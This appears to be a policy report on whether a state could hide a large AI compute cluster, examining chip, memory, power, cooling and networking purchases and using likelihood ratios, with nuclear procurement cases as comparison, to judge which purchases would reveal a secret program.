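China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started making HBM3E, but only in small quantities. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported the first output in August. In late October, sources told Reuters that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although its yield, the share of chips that are usable, was only 20 to 30 percent. SK Hynix's yield is around 70 percent. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

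Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Two days later, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a design with twice the density of data connections of the chips its Korean rivals mass-produce. But this is only a design, and CXMT's yields show that a company with a design can still be far from supplying HBM in volume. Those yields also make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026.

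Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. That growth will also make foreign HBM purchases a less reliable sign of how many accelerators China can make.

### The processor dies from Taiwan

American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei still got millions of TSMC dies through an intermediary. According to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, TSMC made nearly three million of them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than two million.

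Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during packaging. If Huawei had put all the dies into 910Cs, two million dies would have made 750,000 working chips, and 2.9 million would have made nearly 1.1 million. Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 H100e per chip, so the diverted dies would have provided roughly 600,000 to 870,000 H100e. That is about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for the finished chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relied on these dies in those two years, when it shipped 507,000 and then 805,000 Ascends.

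TSMC knew more about this order than most suppliers know about theirs. A chip factory works from the customer's complete design, and this order was for so many dies that it was unclear who would buy the finished accelerators. Yet the diversion came to light only when researchers found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B in October 2024. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

In January 2025 the US government introduced a rule that largely limits orders for advanced chips to approved chip designers. The committee complains that the rule still has exceptions for simpler chips. A secret program could be harder to catch than Huawei was. The researchers needed an Ascend to examine, and Huawei sells Ascends, but chips that go straight from the factory to a hidden cluster would never reach a customer who might take one apart.

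### Machines, spare parts and service visits

A state that makes its own dies needs specialized machines, the most important of which is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and none of these machines has gone to China. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines instead and prints the finest patterns in several steps.

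China bought large numbers of those older machines, and its share of ASML's sales of them rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In 2024 China spent $38 billion on products and services from ASML and other major foreign suppliers. These figures revealed a national effort to expand chipmaking, but so much equipment was going to so many plants that the orders could not show what any one plant would make.

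A buyer can also transfer machines after delivery. SiEn and Pensun, two Chinese chip companies, told American suppliers that they would use their equipment only for older kinds of chips, and they denied any link with Huawei. In early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources, they and a Huawei factory finished transferring machines to SMIC's most advanced plant. The transfer inside China produced no new export record. Before any machine moved, though, a supplier could have noticed that SiEn and Pensun had too few customers to use all the equipment they had bought. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case had also bought more than it could use.

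Chipmaking machines need replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as they run. This makes them a better ongoing source of evidence than accelerators, which a hidden cluster can run for years without contacting Nvidia. A service engineer can see which machines are in a building and how heavily the plant uses them. But Chinese plants have upgraded old ASML machines with secondhand parts and outside engineers, so ASML may not learn of the work.

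American officials can rarely check for themselves. They need permission from the Chinese government, which can take weeks or months, and security personnel escort them. The committee wants to ban servicing at China's advanced plants altogether. That could reduce production, but it would also end some of the visits that show foreign companies what those plants are doing.

Working plants also use silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and purified gases. A sudden rise in orders for these would suggest that a plant was expanding, but it would not show whether the plant made accelerators or phone chips, since both need the same materials.

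### Could a state hide a chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could hide a factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. Its builder would also need hundreds of machines from suppliers who all know what the machines are for, and then parts to keep them running.

Experience in China mostly supports their view. Huawei runs secretive research centers to develop its own EUV machines, yet a Shenzhen investor told people to look for one of the centers on Google Earth. Reuters learned that another chipmaker, Huali, was preparing a production line for advanced 7-nanometer chips while the plant was still free of American restrictions.

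It is easier to hide who controls a chip factory, or what it makes, than to hide the factory itself. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, repeats an allegation that Huawei controls at least 11 chip factories, all in plain view, through state-owned companies. Huawei denies this. SMIC began making 7-nanometer chips in July 2021, but outsiders learned of this only the next year. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will keep its capacity and yields opaque, and warns that the United States may discover major advances one to two years late.

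Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is also weaker if a dangerous project needs less computing power, because a state could then use simpler chips, which need a smaller and less complex plant. Kemp's argument about homemade centrifuges similarly relies on an old design. Koopmanschap and Barten expect even this smaller plant to be easier to find than the cluster it supplies.

### Diverting chips from a known factory

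A state with a working chip industry has little reason to build a secret factory. A known plant can keep supplying its ordinary customers while sending some of its chips to a hidden site. The plant's foreign purchases would look the same as before, and the state would need no front company or false end-user statement.

The amounts are small compared with Huawei's total production. The larger hidden cluster would take about 11 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and the smaller one about 1 percent. To notice that they were missing, an analyst would need a good estimate of how many chips the factories made:

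chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

For the Ascend 910C, CSIS estimates about 80 dies per wafer, a die yield of 20 percent and a packaging yield of 75 percent. One wafer therefore gives

80 × 0.20 × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 6 chips

and a cluster of 100,000 H100e, or about 125,000 of these chips, would need some 21,000 wafers. SMIC was aiming to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate it could make the dies in less than two weeks, if it stopped making everything else. Counting SMIC's machines can set an upper limit on its production, but that limit is far too high to reveal one missing cluster.

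Yields are a bigger problem because they can change without any purchase. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had reached 40 percent, while CSIS's sources insisted it was still 20. The higher yield would give twice as many chips from the same wafers. A much smaller error would be enough to hide a cluster. If a plant reported a yield of 20 percent but achieved 22.5, it would have an eighth more dies than it admitted. At Huawei's estimated output for 2026, that would be 110,000 H100e, if Huawei could get the memory.

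Published production estimates differ too much to establish how many accelerators a state is making. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. Part of the difference may come from whether an estimate includes chips with dies made in Taiwan.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits how many 910Cs a plant can finish, even if its die yield improves, so an analyst who knew that supply could set an upper limit on estimated production. Customers might also notice missing chips, but they already face shortages, and Huawei and other Chinese designers have raised prices by 20 to 50 percent. A customer who received fewer chips than promised would probably blame poor yields.

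Inspectors inside the factories could do much better by counting the wafers that enter, the dies that pass testing and the chips that leave the packaging plant. They would also have to see the rejected dies destroyed, because an unknown share of them still work at lower performance, according to CSIS. Without that access, foreign governments would need a source inside the company or its internal production records.

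### Which states have this option

Among countries facing broad US chip controls, only China makes advanced accelerators in large numbers, and it still depends on foreign chipmaking machines and memory. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that more than 2,000 Chinese companies were working to make the country over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Even if they succeed, China would have to import the rest.

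The United States has Nvidia and Micron, but TSMC makes most American accelerators. A secret American cluster could take chips from the huge number that American companies already buy. South Korea has two of the three main HBM makers, and Samsung also manufactures processors for other companies. Taiwan has TSMC's factories and packaging plants. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on ASML for the most advanced lithography, but they already have working plants from which a government could divert chips.

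Most other states would have to import accelerators or rent them. Iran and North Korea both built centrifuges, but neither has an industry that could make an advanced accelerator. Most rich countries also lack one, including the Gulf states that are buying large AI clusters. A secret program in any of these places would leave the kinds of traces that smugglers have left, unless it could take chips from a cluster the state had bought openly.

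## Do power, cooling and networking purchases give a cluster away?

A state that diverts accelerators from its own factories may leave no chip purchase for outsiders to notice. It still has to power, cool and connect the chips, and some of the equipment for this is so scarce in 2026 that buyers wait years for it. Having to order that equipment long in advance from one of a few suppliers could expose the state, but its order may not stand out if other customers are waiting for the same equipment.

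### Transformers and switchgear

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage. A large site on the transmission grid uses power transformers to lower that voltage, then smaller distribution transformers to lower it again for the servers. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, lets operators cut off one part of the site without shutting down the rest. The larger hidden cluster, at 100,000 H100e, would probably need one or two power transformers and about 48 distribution transformers. The smaller cluster, at 10,000 H100e and 10 to 12 MW, could often connect to a local line and use only distribution transformers.

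The largest power transformers have the longest waits. They weigh up to 450 metric tons, and skilled workers wind their copper coils by hand, according to S&P Global. The International Energy Agency (IEA, not the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA) surveyed the industry for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) and found waits of up to four years. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites the research firm Wood Mackenzie's average of 128 weeks in mid-2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The IEA's figure is a maximum and Rystad Energy's are minimums, so the estimates are closer than they look.

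During a wait that long, the maker and the customer exchange drawings, payments and test results, and someone has to arrange special transport for the finished unit. An investigator who obtained these records would learn only that someone at a certain address wanted a lot of electricity, which is true of many legitimate customers. Rystad Energy expects investment in electricity grids to pass $650 billion in 2026, twice the 2020 level. Demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026), partly because every new wind or solar farm needs one. Small transformers are no more revealing. Factories and vehicle-charging stations compete with data centers for one common type, according to Power Magazine.

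Lawful data centers are also a big part of the market for electrical equipment. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the American market for data-center electrical equipment is worth $20 billion and could reach $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*).

China can buy all of this at home. It has about 60 percent of the world's capacity to make transformers (Zheng, *Role as transformer producer enhanced*, 2026), and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) counts around 3,000 companies in the industry. Their output in 2025 exceeded 300 billion yuan, or $43.5 billion (Transformer Technology, *China's Transformer Output Exceeds $43.5 Billion in 2025*, 2026). Exports were 64.6 billion yuan (Yicai Global, *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*), so nearly four-fifths of the output by value stayed in China. No foreign supplier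 or customs office would have a record of 50 more transformers sold within China. The leading Chinese makers are booked past 2027 (Caixin Global, *China's Power Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026), but a government that badly wanted a few units could probably get a factory to make them first.

Many other states would have to import large transformers. Even the United States imports them. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports an estimate that imports would supply 80 percent of large high-voltage US transformers in a single year. The foreign maker would have a record of the sale, but the named customer could be the national grid company, which buys such transformers regularly.

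### Gas turbines and diesel generators

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a search of electricity companies' records would miss a cluster that generates its own power off the grid. But generating that power would add a purchase from one of the most concentrated industries on the list, heavy-duty gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have taken about 90 percent of orders for these turbines since 2015, according to Argus.

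Jaffe (2026) reports turbine order books of 116 gigawatts (GW) for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. More than half of GE Vernova's total is slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule before a firm order, according to Turbomachinery International (2026). Jaffe also reports that GE Vernova is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. A secret program that needed a new turbine might therefore have to contact a manufacturer five years before the cluster could start.

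Gas turbines have many more customers than flow-forming machines did, so a secret cluster's order would stand out less, even though three sales departments could together see nearly every order, as the few makers of flow-forming machines once could. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that annual demand has passed 100 GW, three times its level before the pandemic. Some customers want power for data centers, while others want a secure national supply or a backup for wind and solar power. The larger cluster's 119 MW is about 0.1 percent of a year's demand. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* reports that Wood Mackenzie projects a price of $600 per kilowatt for 2027. At that price, the cluster's turbines would cost about $71 million, or 2 percent of its budget.

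A national electricity company also has an ordinary reason to buy a turbine much bigger than the cluster needs. If it bought a 400 MW turbine and sent 30 percent of the output to a secret site, the sale would look normal to the manufacturer.

Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, match a cluster's power needs more closely. Two to four of the common models would be enough to power the larger cluster. GE Vernova signed contracts for 61 of them in one quarter of 2026. Megaproject (2025) reports that airlines compete with power companies for the parts, so a shortage of these turbines can have little to do with AI.

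In the United States, turbines often need public permits. Epoch AI used such permits to help estimate the size of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A government hiding its own cluster could choose not to publish the permits.

Diesel generators have a much wider market, with many makers and customers that include hospitals, factories and telephone exchanges. An order for one 3 MW generator would be unremarkable, but few sites except data centers need enough backup power to explain an order for 40 identical ones at a single address. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes rows of generators along the main hall as typical of the largest American sites, though a secret program can do without generators.

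### Chillers and cooling towers

An accelerator turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and much of the equipment that removes that heat from the building is ordinary air-conditioning plant. ABI Research's *Data Center Cooling Market* put worldwide spending on data-center cooling at $17.45 billion in 2023 and the market share of established commercial heating and air-conditioning suppliers at 47 percent. These suppliers sell similar machines for offices, hospitals and shopping centers.

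What makes a cooling purchase look odd is its size compared with the building. Koopmanschap and Barten work this out for three sizes of cluster:

| Cluster | Heat | Usual equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Large water-cooled chillers with cooling towers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
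| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. Large water-cooled systems of this kind are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of large towers would look unusual beside a building that small.

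Koopmanschap and Barten consider what a satellite could see, but a supplier could also notice that a building produces a lot of heat for its size. An engineer designing a cooling system asks for both figures. Ten megawatts in 2,000 square meters is 5 kilowatts per square meter, roughly 50 times what an office needs, so the engineer would recognize a computer hall or some unusual industrial process. A distributor selling six chillers from a catalog might never ask for these figures.

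An invoice also gives a better measure of the cluster than a satellite image does, because it lists the rated cooling capacity. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity partly by counting fans in satellite images, and it warns that the true capacity can be twice or half its estimate.

A hidden program could forgo the most economical equipment and use many separate chillers, as Colossus 2 does, or perhaps only outdoor fans. It could also spread the chips over more buildings. If the larger cluster were divided among 20 sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* imagines, each site would still produce 5 or 6 MW of heat, around the point where large water-cooled plant becomes economical. Reducing each site to a hospital's 1 MW would take more than 100 sites. Each order would then look ordinary, but a contractor who equipped many of the buildings would know that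 they were all computer halls.

### Coolant distribution units and cold plates

The equipment inside the hall has far fewer uses. Coolant distribution units (CDUs) pump liquid to the servers, where it flows through cold plates, metal blocks pressed against the chips. Data centers spent close to $3 billion on liquid cooling in 2025, about twice the 2024 total, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026). The biggest cloud companies account for a substantial share. Much of the rest goes into colocation sites, which rent space to other companies for their servers, and many of these sites are built for AI.

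The market for coolant distribution units (CDUs) is growing quickly but is still small compared with the markets for transformers and turbines. MarketPublishers' *Global Coolant Distribution Unit for Data Centers Market 2026* reports that about 88,000 CDUs were sold in 2025 at an average of $15,000, mostly for data centers. The larger hidden cluster would need 69, or less than 0.1 percent of that number. The order would be more noticeable than this share suggests, because $15,000 buys only a fairly small unit. A CDU for eight GB300 racks has to carry nearly a megawatt of heat, and suppliers sell fewer of that size.

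*Global Coolant Distribution Units (CDUs)*, a market survey, names 16 major makers, including Vertiv, Schneider Electric and the Chinese companies Envicool and Kehua Data. China could therefore also buy CDUs at home. The wait elsewhere can be long. In Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*, the head of LiquidStack, an American maker, said that demand was four to five times supply and some competitors needed a year to deliver. He had just doubled his factory's capacity, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

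Upsite Technologies' *In the Absence of a Liquid Cooling Supply Chain* reports an Omdia forecast that cold plate sales will reach 4 million a year by the end of 2025 and more than 9 million within another three years. But a cluster owner may never order one, because new AI racks arrive with the cold plates and coolant pipes already inside, as Roland Berger's *Power not GPUs is the limiting factor for AI data centers* explains. Only a state that builds its own racks would have to get them separately, and a good machine shop could probably make them.

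If an unknown trading company ordered a dozen megawatt-size coolant distribution units (CDUs), the seller could be fairly sure that they were for an AI cluster or a supercomputer, since a hospital or a paper mill has no use for them. The seller would also have to know something about the racks, because the flow and pressure of the coolant must suit them. But the order would only show what the customer was building, and not who would use it. Colocation companies routinely order CDUs for tenants they don't name.

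### Switches and optical transceivers

Ordinary companies also buy network switches, but not thousands of the fastest models. The main makers of data-center switches include Nvidia, Cisco, Arista and the Chinese companies Huawei and H3C, according to a Dell'Oro Group list in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026). Arista alone took in $3.04 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

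The transceivers that join switches by optical fiber are easier to count. Companies shipped almost 20 million that carry at least 400 gigabits a second in the first quarter of 2026, 145 percent more than a year earlier, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). The 238,000 transceivers in the larger hidden cluster would equal about one day's shipments. The research firm TrendForce values the market for AI transceivers at $16.5 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI optical transceiver market to grow 57% to US$26bn in 2026* (2026).

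Telephone companies and ordinary cloud services also use fast optics, but AI drives demand for the fastest types. Most fast transceivers are now 800-gigabit models, which Cignal AI calls the workhorse of AI data centers. An order for 200,000 of them is therefore strong evidence of a large cluster, and it roughly indicates the cluster's size. At four to six transceivers per GPU, 238,000 would serve about 40,000 to 60,000 GPUs. This estimate could help an analyst who can't see the GPU purchase because the chips came from a domestic factory.

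The method is less useful against China because a Chinese company, Innolight, leads the world in fast optical modules by a wide margin. A Chinese program could order from Innolight without any foreign company learning the customer's name. Innolight does depend on scarce indium phosphide laser chips, but the chips' suppliers would see only its total demand, which already includes millions of modules for American cloud companies.

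The shortage of optics may also make individual orders harder to interpret. IEEE ComSoc puts demand about 30 percent above supply and reports that cloud companies now use five to seven suppliers, up from two or three. A large order from an unfamiliar customer therefore has a plausible commercial explanation. One customer's inquiries to seven makers could also be mistaken for seven clusters.

Dividing a cluster among distant buildings can require a distinctive purchase. Ordinary data-center transceivers cover short distances, so links between cities need coherent modules, which pack more data into the light and send it much farther. In early 2026, a new 800-gigabit type called 800ZR+ was just entering its first large deployment, at Meta, so a little-known customer ordering thousands would stand out. The program could avoid this by using slower modules, which are common. Cignal AI's *Datacom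 Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that the older 400-gigabit generation accounted for almost half of the telecom bandwidth installed in 2025.

Counting transceivers may also become less useful. In a newer design called co-packaged optics, the part that turns electrical signals into light sits beside the switch chip, so customers buy switches with the optics inside instead of ordering hundreds of thousands of separate modules. Cignal AI expects modest use in 2026 and tens of millions of such connections a year by 2030.

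### Why a shortage can hide a buyer

The equipment with the longest waits is mostly the equipment with the most ordinary customers:

| Item | Wait or shortage | Larger cluster's share of the market | Main buyers besides AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | One to four years | 0.06% of the factory capacity due to open in 2026 | Grids, power plants, factories |
| Gas turbines | About five years | 0.1% of a year's demand | Power companies |
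| CDUs | Up to a year from some makers | 0.08% of 2025 sales | Supercomputer centers |
| Fast transceivers | Demand 30% above supply | 0.3% of a year's shipments, at the early-2026 rate | Cloud and telephone companies |

The hidden cluster's share is tiny in every row, so the size of its order would not give it away. Who else might have placed the order matters much more. Transformers are scarce because grids, wind farms, factories and data centers all want them, and those other buyers give a secret buyer cover. Difficulty obtaining maraging steel could delay Libya's centrifuges, but orders for it were still distinctive because few other buyers wanted it.

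CDUs and transceivers fall between the two. They are scarce because of AI, so a large order is good evidence that someone is building a cluster. But thousands of lawful buildings contain the same equipment, and some lawful customers are secretive. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because rental deals are sometimes secret. Lawful buyers can also come from outside the AI industry. For example, Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, has sold all the capacity of a site with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs (about 25,000 H100e) and is considering another 20,000 GPUs.

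A supplier will suspect concealment only if something else looks wrong. The customer might give a false address, refuse to name the rack model, or claim to be equipping an office. A long wait gives the supplier more time to notice such things and more chances to visit the site, but it also gives a careful buyer time to prepare good answers.

### Using a factory's power supply

A state could plausibly avoid ordering large power equipment by putting the cluster inside a steel or aluminum plant that already has it. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the customers that, like a cluster, draw large amounts of power day and night. An aluminum smelter is a closer match than a steelworks with electric furnaces, where power use rises and falls because the furnaces melt metal in batches.

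The smaller cluster would fit easily. Large smelters draw several hundred megawatts, so 12 MW would be a few percent of the total, and the plant could make slightly less metal. The larger cluster would take the place of real production. Making a tonne of aluminum uses about 14 megawatt-hours, so 119 MW running all year could produce

119 × 8,760 ÷ 14 ≈ 74,000 tonnes

If the plant stopped making that much metal but kept using as much electricity, it would also stop buying about 150,000 tonnes of alumina (refined ore) a year, and its suppliers would notice. The state could avoid this by using a plant that had already closed, but then a neighbor or an electricity company might wonder why it was drawing full power again.

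With a plant like this, the program wouldn't need a new grid connection, large transformers, high-voltage switchgear or gas turbines. A steelworks may also have cooling towers and pumps that the cluster could use. The program would still need smaller electrical equipment, including dozens of distribution transformers, because a smelter converts its power into a very large direct current that servers can't use. It would also need coolant distribution units, network switches, transceivers and the accelerators themselves.

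So the purchases the state avoided would mostly be the weakest evidence of an AI cluster. It would still have to buy more revealing equipment, such as coolant distribution units (CDUs), which would look much stranger arriving at a steelworks than at a data center. Analysts would mainly lose warning time, because an order for a large transformer or a turbine can come years before a cluster starts, while the program could wait to buy the optics and CDUs until much closer to the day it switched on the chips.

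## Which purchases are distinctive enough to betray a state program?

A steelworks that orders 69 large coolant distribution units (CDUs) looks odd, and so does a trading company that wants rotor steel. To compare evidence of such different kinds, an analyst can use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a secret program exists than if it does not. The rule for using it is

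posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what the analyst believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express what they should believe afterward. A 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. If an order is 20 times as probable with a secret program as without one, the odds become 20 to 99, or a chance of about 17 percent. If the order is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if the goods look alarming.

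The IAEA sorts evidence in a similar way, but uses words as grades. Its *Physical Model*, an internal guide for safeguards staff, describes each process for making nuclear material and lists signs that a state is using it. *Integrating IAEA’s Physical Model with JRC’s The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013) explains that the agency grades each sign as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to that process. Some signs rank as less than weak, and outsiders can't see any of the grades.

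### Counting look-alikes

Analysts rarely know a likelihood ratio, but they can often estimate how many innocent buyers would place the same order. If secret programs place s such orders a year on average and innocent buyers place n, the chance that any one order belongs to a secret program is

s / (s + n)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose honest buyers around the world place 50 orders a year for 20 tons or more of maraging steel, and secret centrifuge programs place one every four years. The prior odds that such an order comes from a secret program are then 0.25 to 50, or 1 to 200. Now suppose the supplier learns that the customer is a trading company that won't name the user. If 80 percent of secret programs would buy this way but only 4 percent of honest customers would, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent.

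Counting orders gives the same answer. Trading companies that won't name the user place 0.2 orders a year for secret programs and 2 for honest customers, so about 9 percent of these orders (0.2 / 2.2) are for secret programs. That easily justifies a few questions, though it isn't proof. The answers may rule out most of the remaining look-alikes, as the request for a uranium hexafluoride instrument did in the American maraging steel case.

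The other example, also with illustrative numbers, is a 100 MW set of transformers, CDUs and accelerators. Suppose companies equip 100 lawful AI data centers of this size each year, and some state equips a secret one every ten years. Both kinds of builder need the whole set, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The chance that a given set belongs to the secret cluster is 0.1 / 100.1, or about 0.1 percent. An analyst who sees these purchases can be almost certain that somebody is building an AI cluster, but has no reason to think it is secret.

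| Innocent look-alikes per year | Chance that the steel is for a secret program | Chance that the 100 MW set is for a secret cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The two columns are similar because the assumed number of secret orders is similar. The steel and the data-center equipment differ in how many innocent buyers each has. To make the 100 MW set as suspicious as the steel, an analyst would have to account for 99 of the 100 lawful projects. Cataloging lawful data centers therefore helps to find a hidden one, even if the hidden one never appears in the catalog.

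A count of an item's plausible buyers has to include those who would use it for something other than the suspected program. Iraq's aluminum tubes had few plausible buyers worldwide, but one of them was Iraq's own conventional rocket program.

### When several purchases count for more than one

A set of purchases can be much more revealing than any single item if the innocent buyers of each item are different companies. Suppose that in one country 20 honest companies buy maraging steel by the ton, 10 buy flow-forming machines and 200 buy pressure gauges for corrosive gas. A rocket maker might need the steel and the machine, while a chip factory needs the gauges. If only one honest company buys all three, an investigator looking for the full set has one innocent buyer to rule out, instead of the 20 who buy the steel.

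Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the separate purchases gives the same result only if, among innocent buyers, buying one item makes buying the others no more likely. But lawful data centers that buy one of these items almost always buy the others too.

Suppose that 100 of the same 100,000 companies run lawful AI data centers, and that there is a 10 percent chance that one more company is hiding a secret cluster. The prior odds for a company picked at random are about 1 to 1,000,000. Large CDUs and accelerators each go only to the 100 data-center companies, or 1 in 1,000, so each purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Large transformers go to 500 companies, which gives a ratio of 200. Multiplying the three gives

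1,000 × 1,000 × 200 = 200 million

and posterior odds of 200 to 1, which looks like near certainty. But the same 100 lawful companies buy all three items. The ratio for the whole set is only 1,000, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1,000. An analyst who multiplied would be 99.5 percent sure of having found a secret program when the true chance was 0.1 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate purchases can exaggerate the nuclear evidence too, because a rocket maker that needs steel is also more likely to need a flow-forming machine. It is safer to count the companies that buy the whole set.

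### Mismatches

For AI clusters, the more useful evidence is a purchase that doesn't fit the buyer. Accelerators may go to a company with no data center, or cooling equipment to a site with no declared computing. Most lawful purchases of the same goods do fit the buyer, so checking for a mismatch rules out most of them.

Commercial smuggling limits how much a missing data center reveals about a state program. Suppose there are four large smuggling operations in addition to the 100 lawful projects in the earlier example. None of the smugglers' front companies has a data center, and one lawful buyer has none ready when its chips arrive, perhaps because construction is late. If half of secret programs would also buy through a company without a data center, we would expect 0.05 such orders a year from secret programs, compared with one from a lawful buyer and four from smugglers. Finding that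 a buyer has nowhere to put its chips would therefore raise the chance of a secret state cluster from 0.1 to 1 percent. The chance that the buyer is hiding the chips' destination would be about 80 percent, but most buyers doing so would be commercial smugglers.

The known cases fit this pattern. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly lacked room for its servers, and Epoch AI counts the difference between Megaspeed's reported imports and the chips at its sites as possible diversion. Neither mismatch pointed to a secret government cluster. False labels don't reveal a state program either. CNAS (2025) reports that smugglers have relabeled shipments as tea or toys. A customs officer who finds GPUs in such a crate knows that someone is hiding them, but a dealer and a state could use the same label.

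Two mismatches that fit together would be much stronger evidence than either alone. Suppose 550 GB300 racks disappear from a front company's warehouse, and a few months later an unexplained site receives 69 CDUs, about the number those racks need. A construction delay could explain the missing racks, and a confidential tenant could explain the CDUs, but neither explains why the quantities match. Smugglers who sell the racks in small lots would not produce this pattern, because their customers would install them in many places.

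*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for mismatches across a whole region. It treats a surge in GPU imports far beyond the needs of declared data centers as a sign that a state is breaking an agreement. Stockpiling by dealers or construction delays could also explain such a surge, but it would still help inspectors decide where to look. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing reported growth with energy use.

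A mismatch is weak evidence if the record of what should be there is incomplete. Krawec describes an AI version of the inventories that nuclear plants give the IAEA, in which data-center operators would confidentially list their chips, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. Without such lists, analysts can't easily tell a hidden site from a lawful one that no one has cataloged.

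### Ranking the purchases

The table uses the IAEA's scale of strong, medium and weak. Each grade is a judgment based on who else buys the item. For nuclear goods, "activity" means enrichment, and for AI goods it means a large AI cluster or the production of its chips. The nuclear grades are for a country with no declared enrichment plant. Rows with better evidence of concealment come first.

| Purchase | Activity | Concealment | Reason |
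|---|---|---|---|
| Finished rotors, rotor bellows or centrifuge bearings | Strong | Strong | Almost nobody else can use them, and a lawful plant would be declared |
| Thousands of accelerators for a company with no data center | Strong | Medium | Few lawful buyers lack a place for them, but smugglers do |
| Large CDUs or fast optics for a site with no declared computing | Strong | Medium | The goods fit only a computer hall, but some lawful tenants are secretive |
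| Maraging steel by the ton | Medium | Medium | Aerospace firms and toolmakers buy it, and suppliers know most of them |
| Flow-forming or balancing machine set up for rotors | Medium | Medium | Few companies need such thin tubes or such precision |
| High-bandwidth memory sold loose | Strong | Weak | Accelerator makers buy nearly all of it, mostly for commercial chips |
| Processor dies for accelerators | Strong | Weak | The factory has the design but may not know the final user |
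| Thousands of accelerators for a known data center | Strong | Weak | Cloud companies place the same order |
| Large CDUs, fast switches and optics for a known data center | Strong | Weak | Every large AI site needs them |
| Ring magnets or aluminum tubes in rotor sizes | Medium | Weak | Loudspeakers, motors and rockets can use similar parts |
| High-frequency converters | Medium | Weak | Fiber factories and other users of fast motors buy them |
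| Magnet iron and hollow copper by the hundred tonnes | Medium | Weak | They suggest enormous magnets, which research laboratories also build |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Medium | Weak | They show that a plant can make chips, but not which chips |
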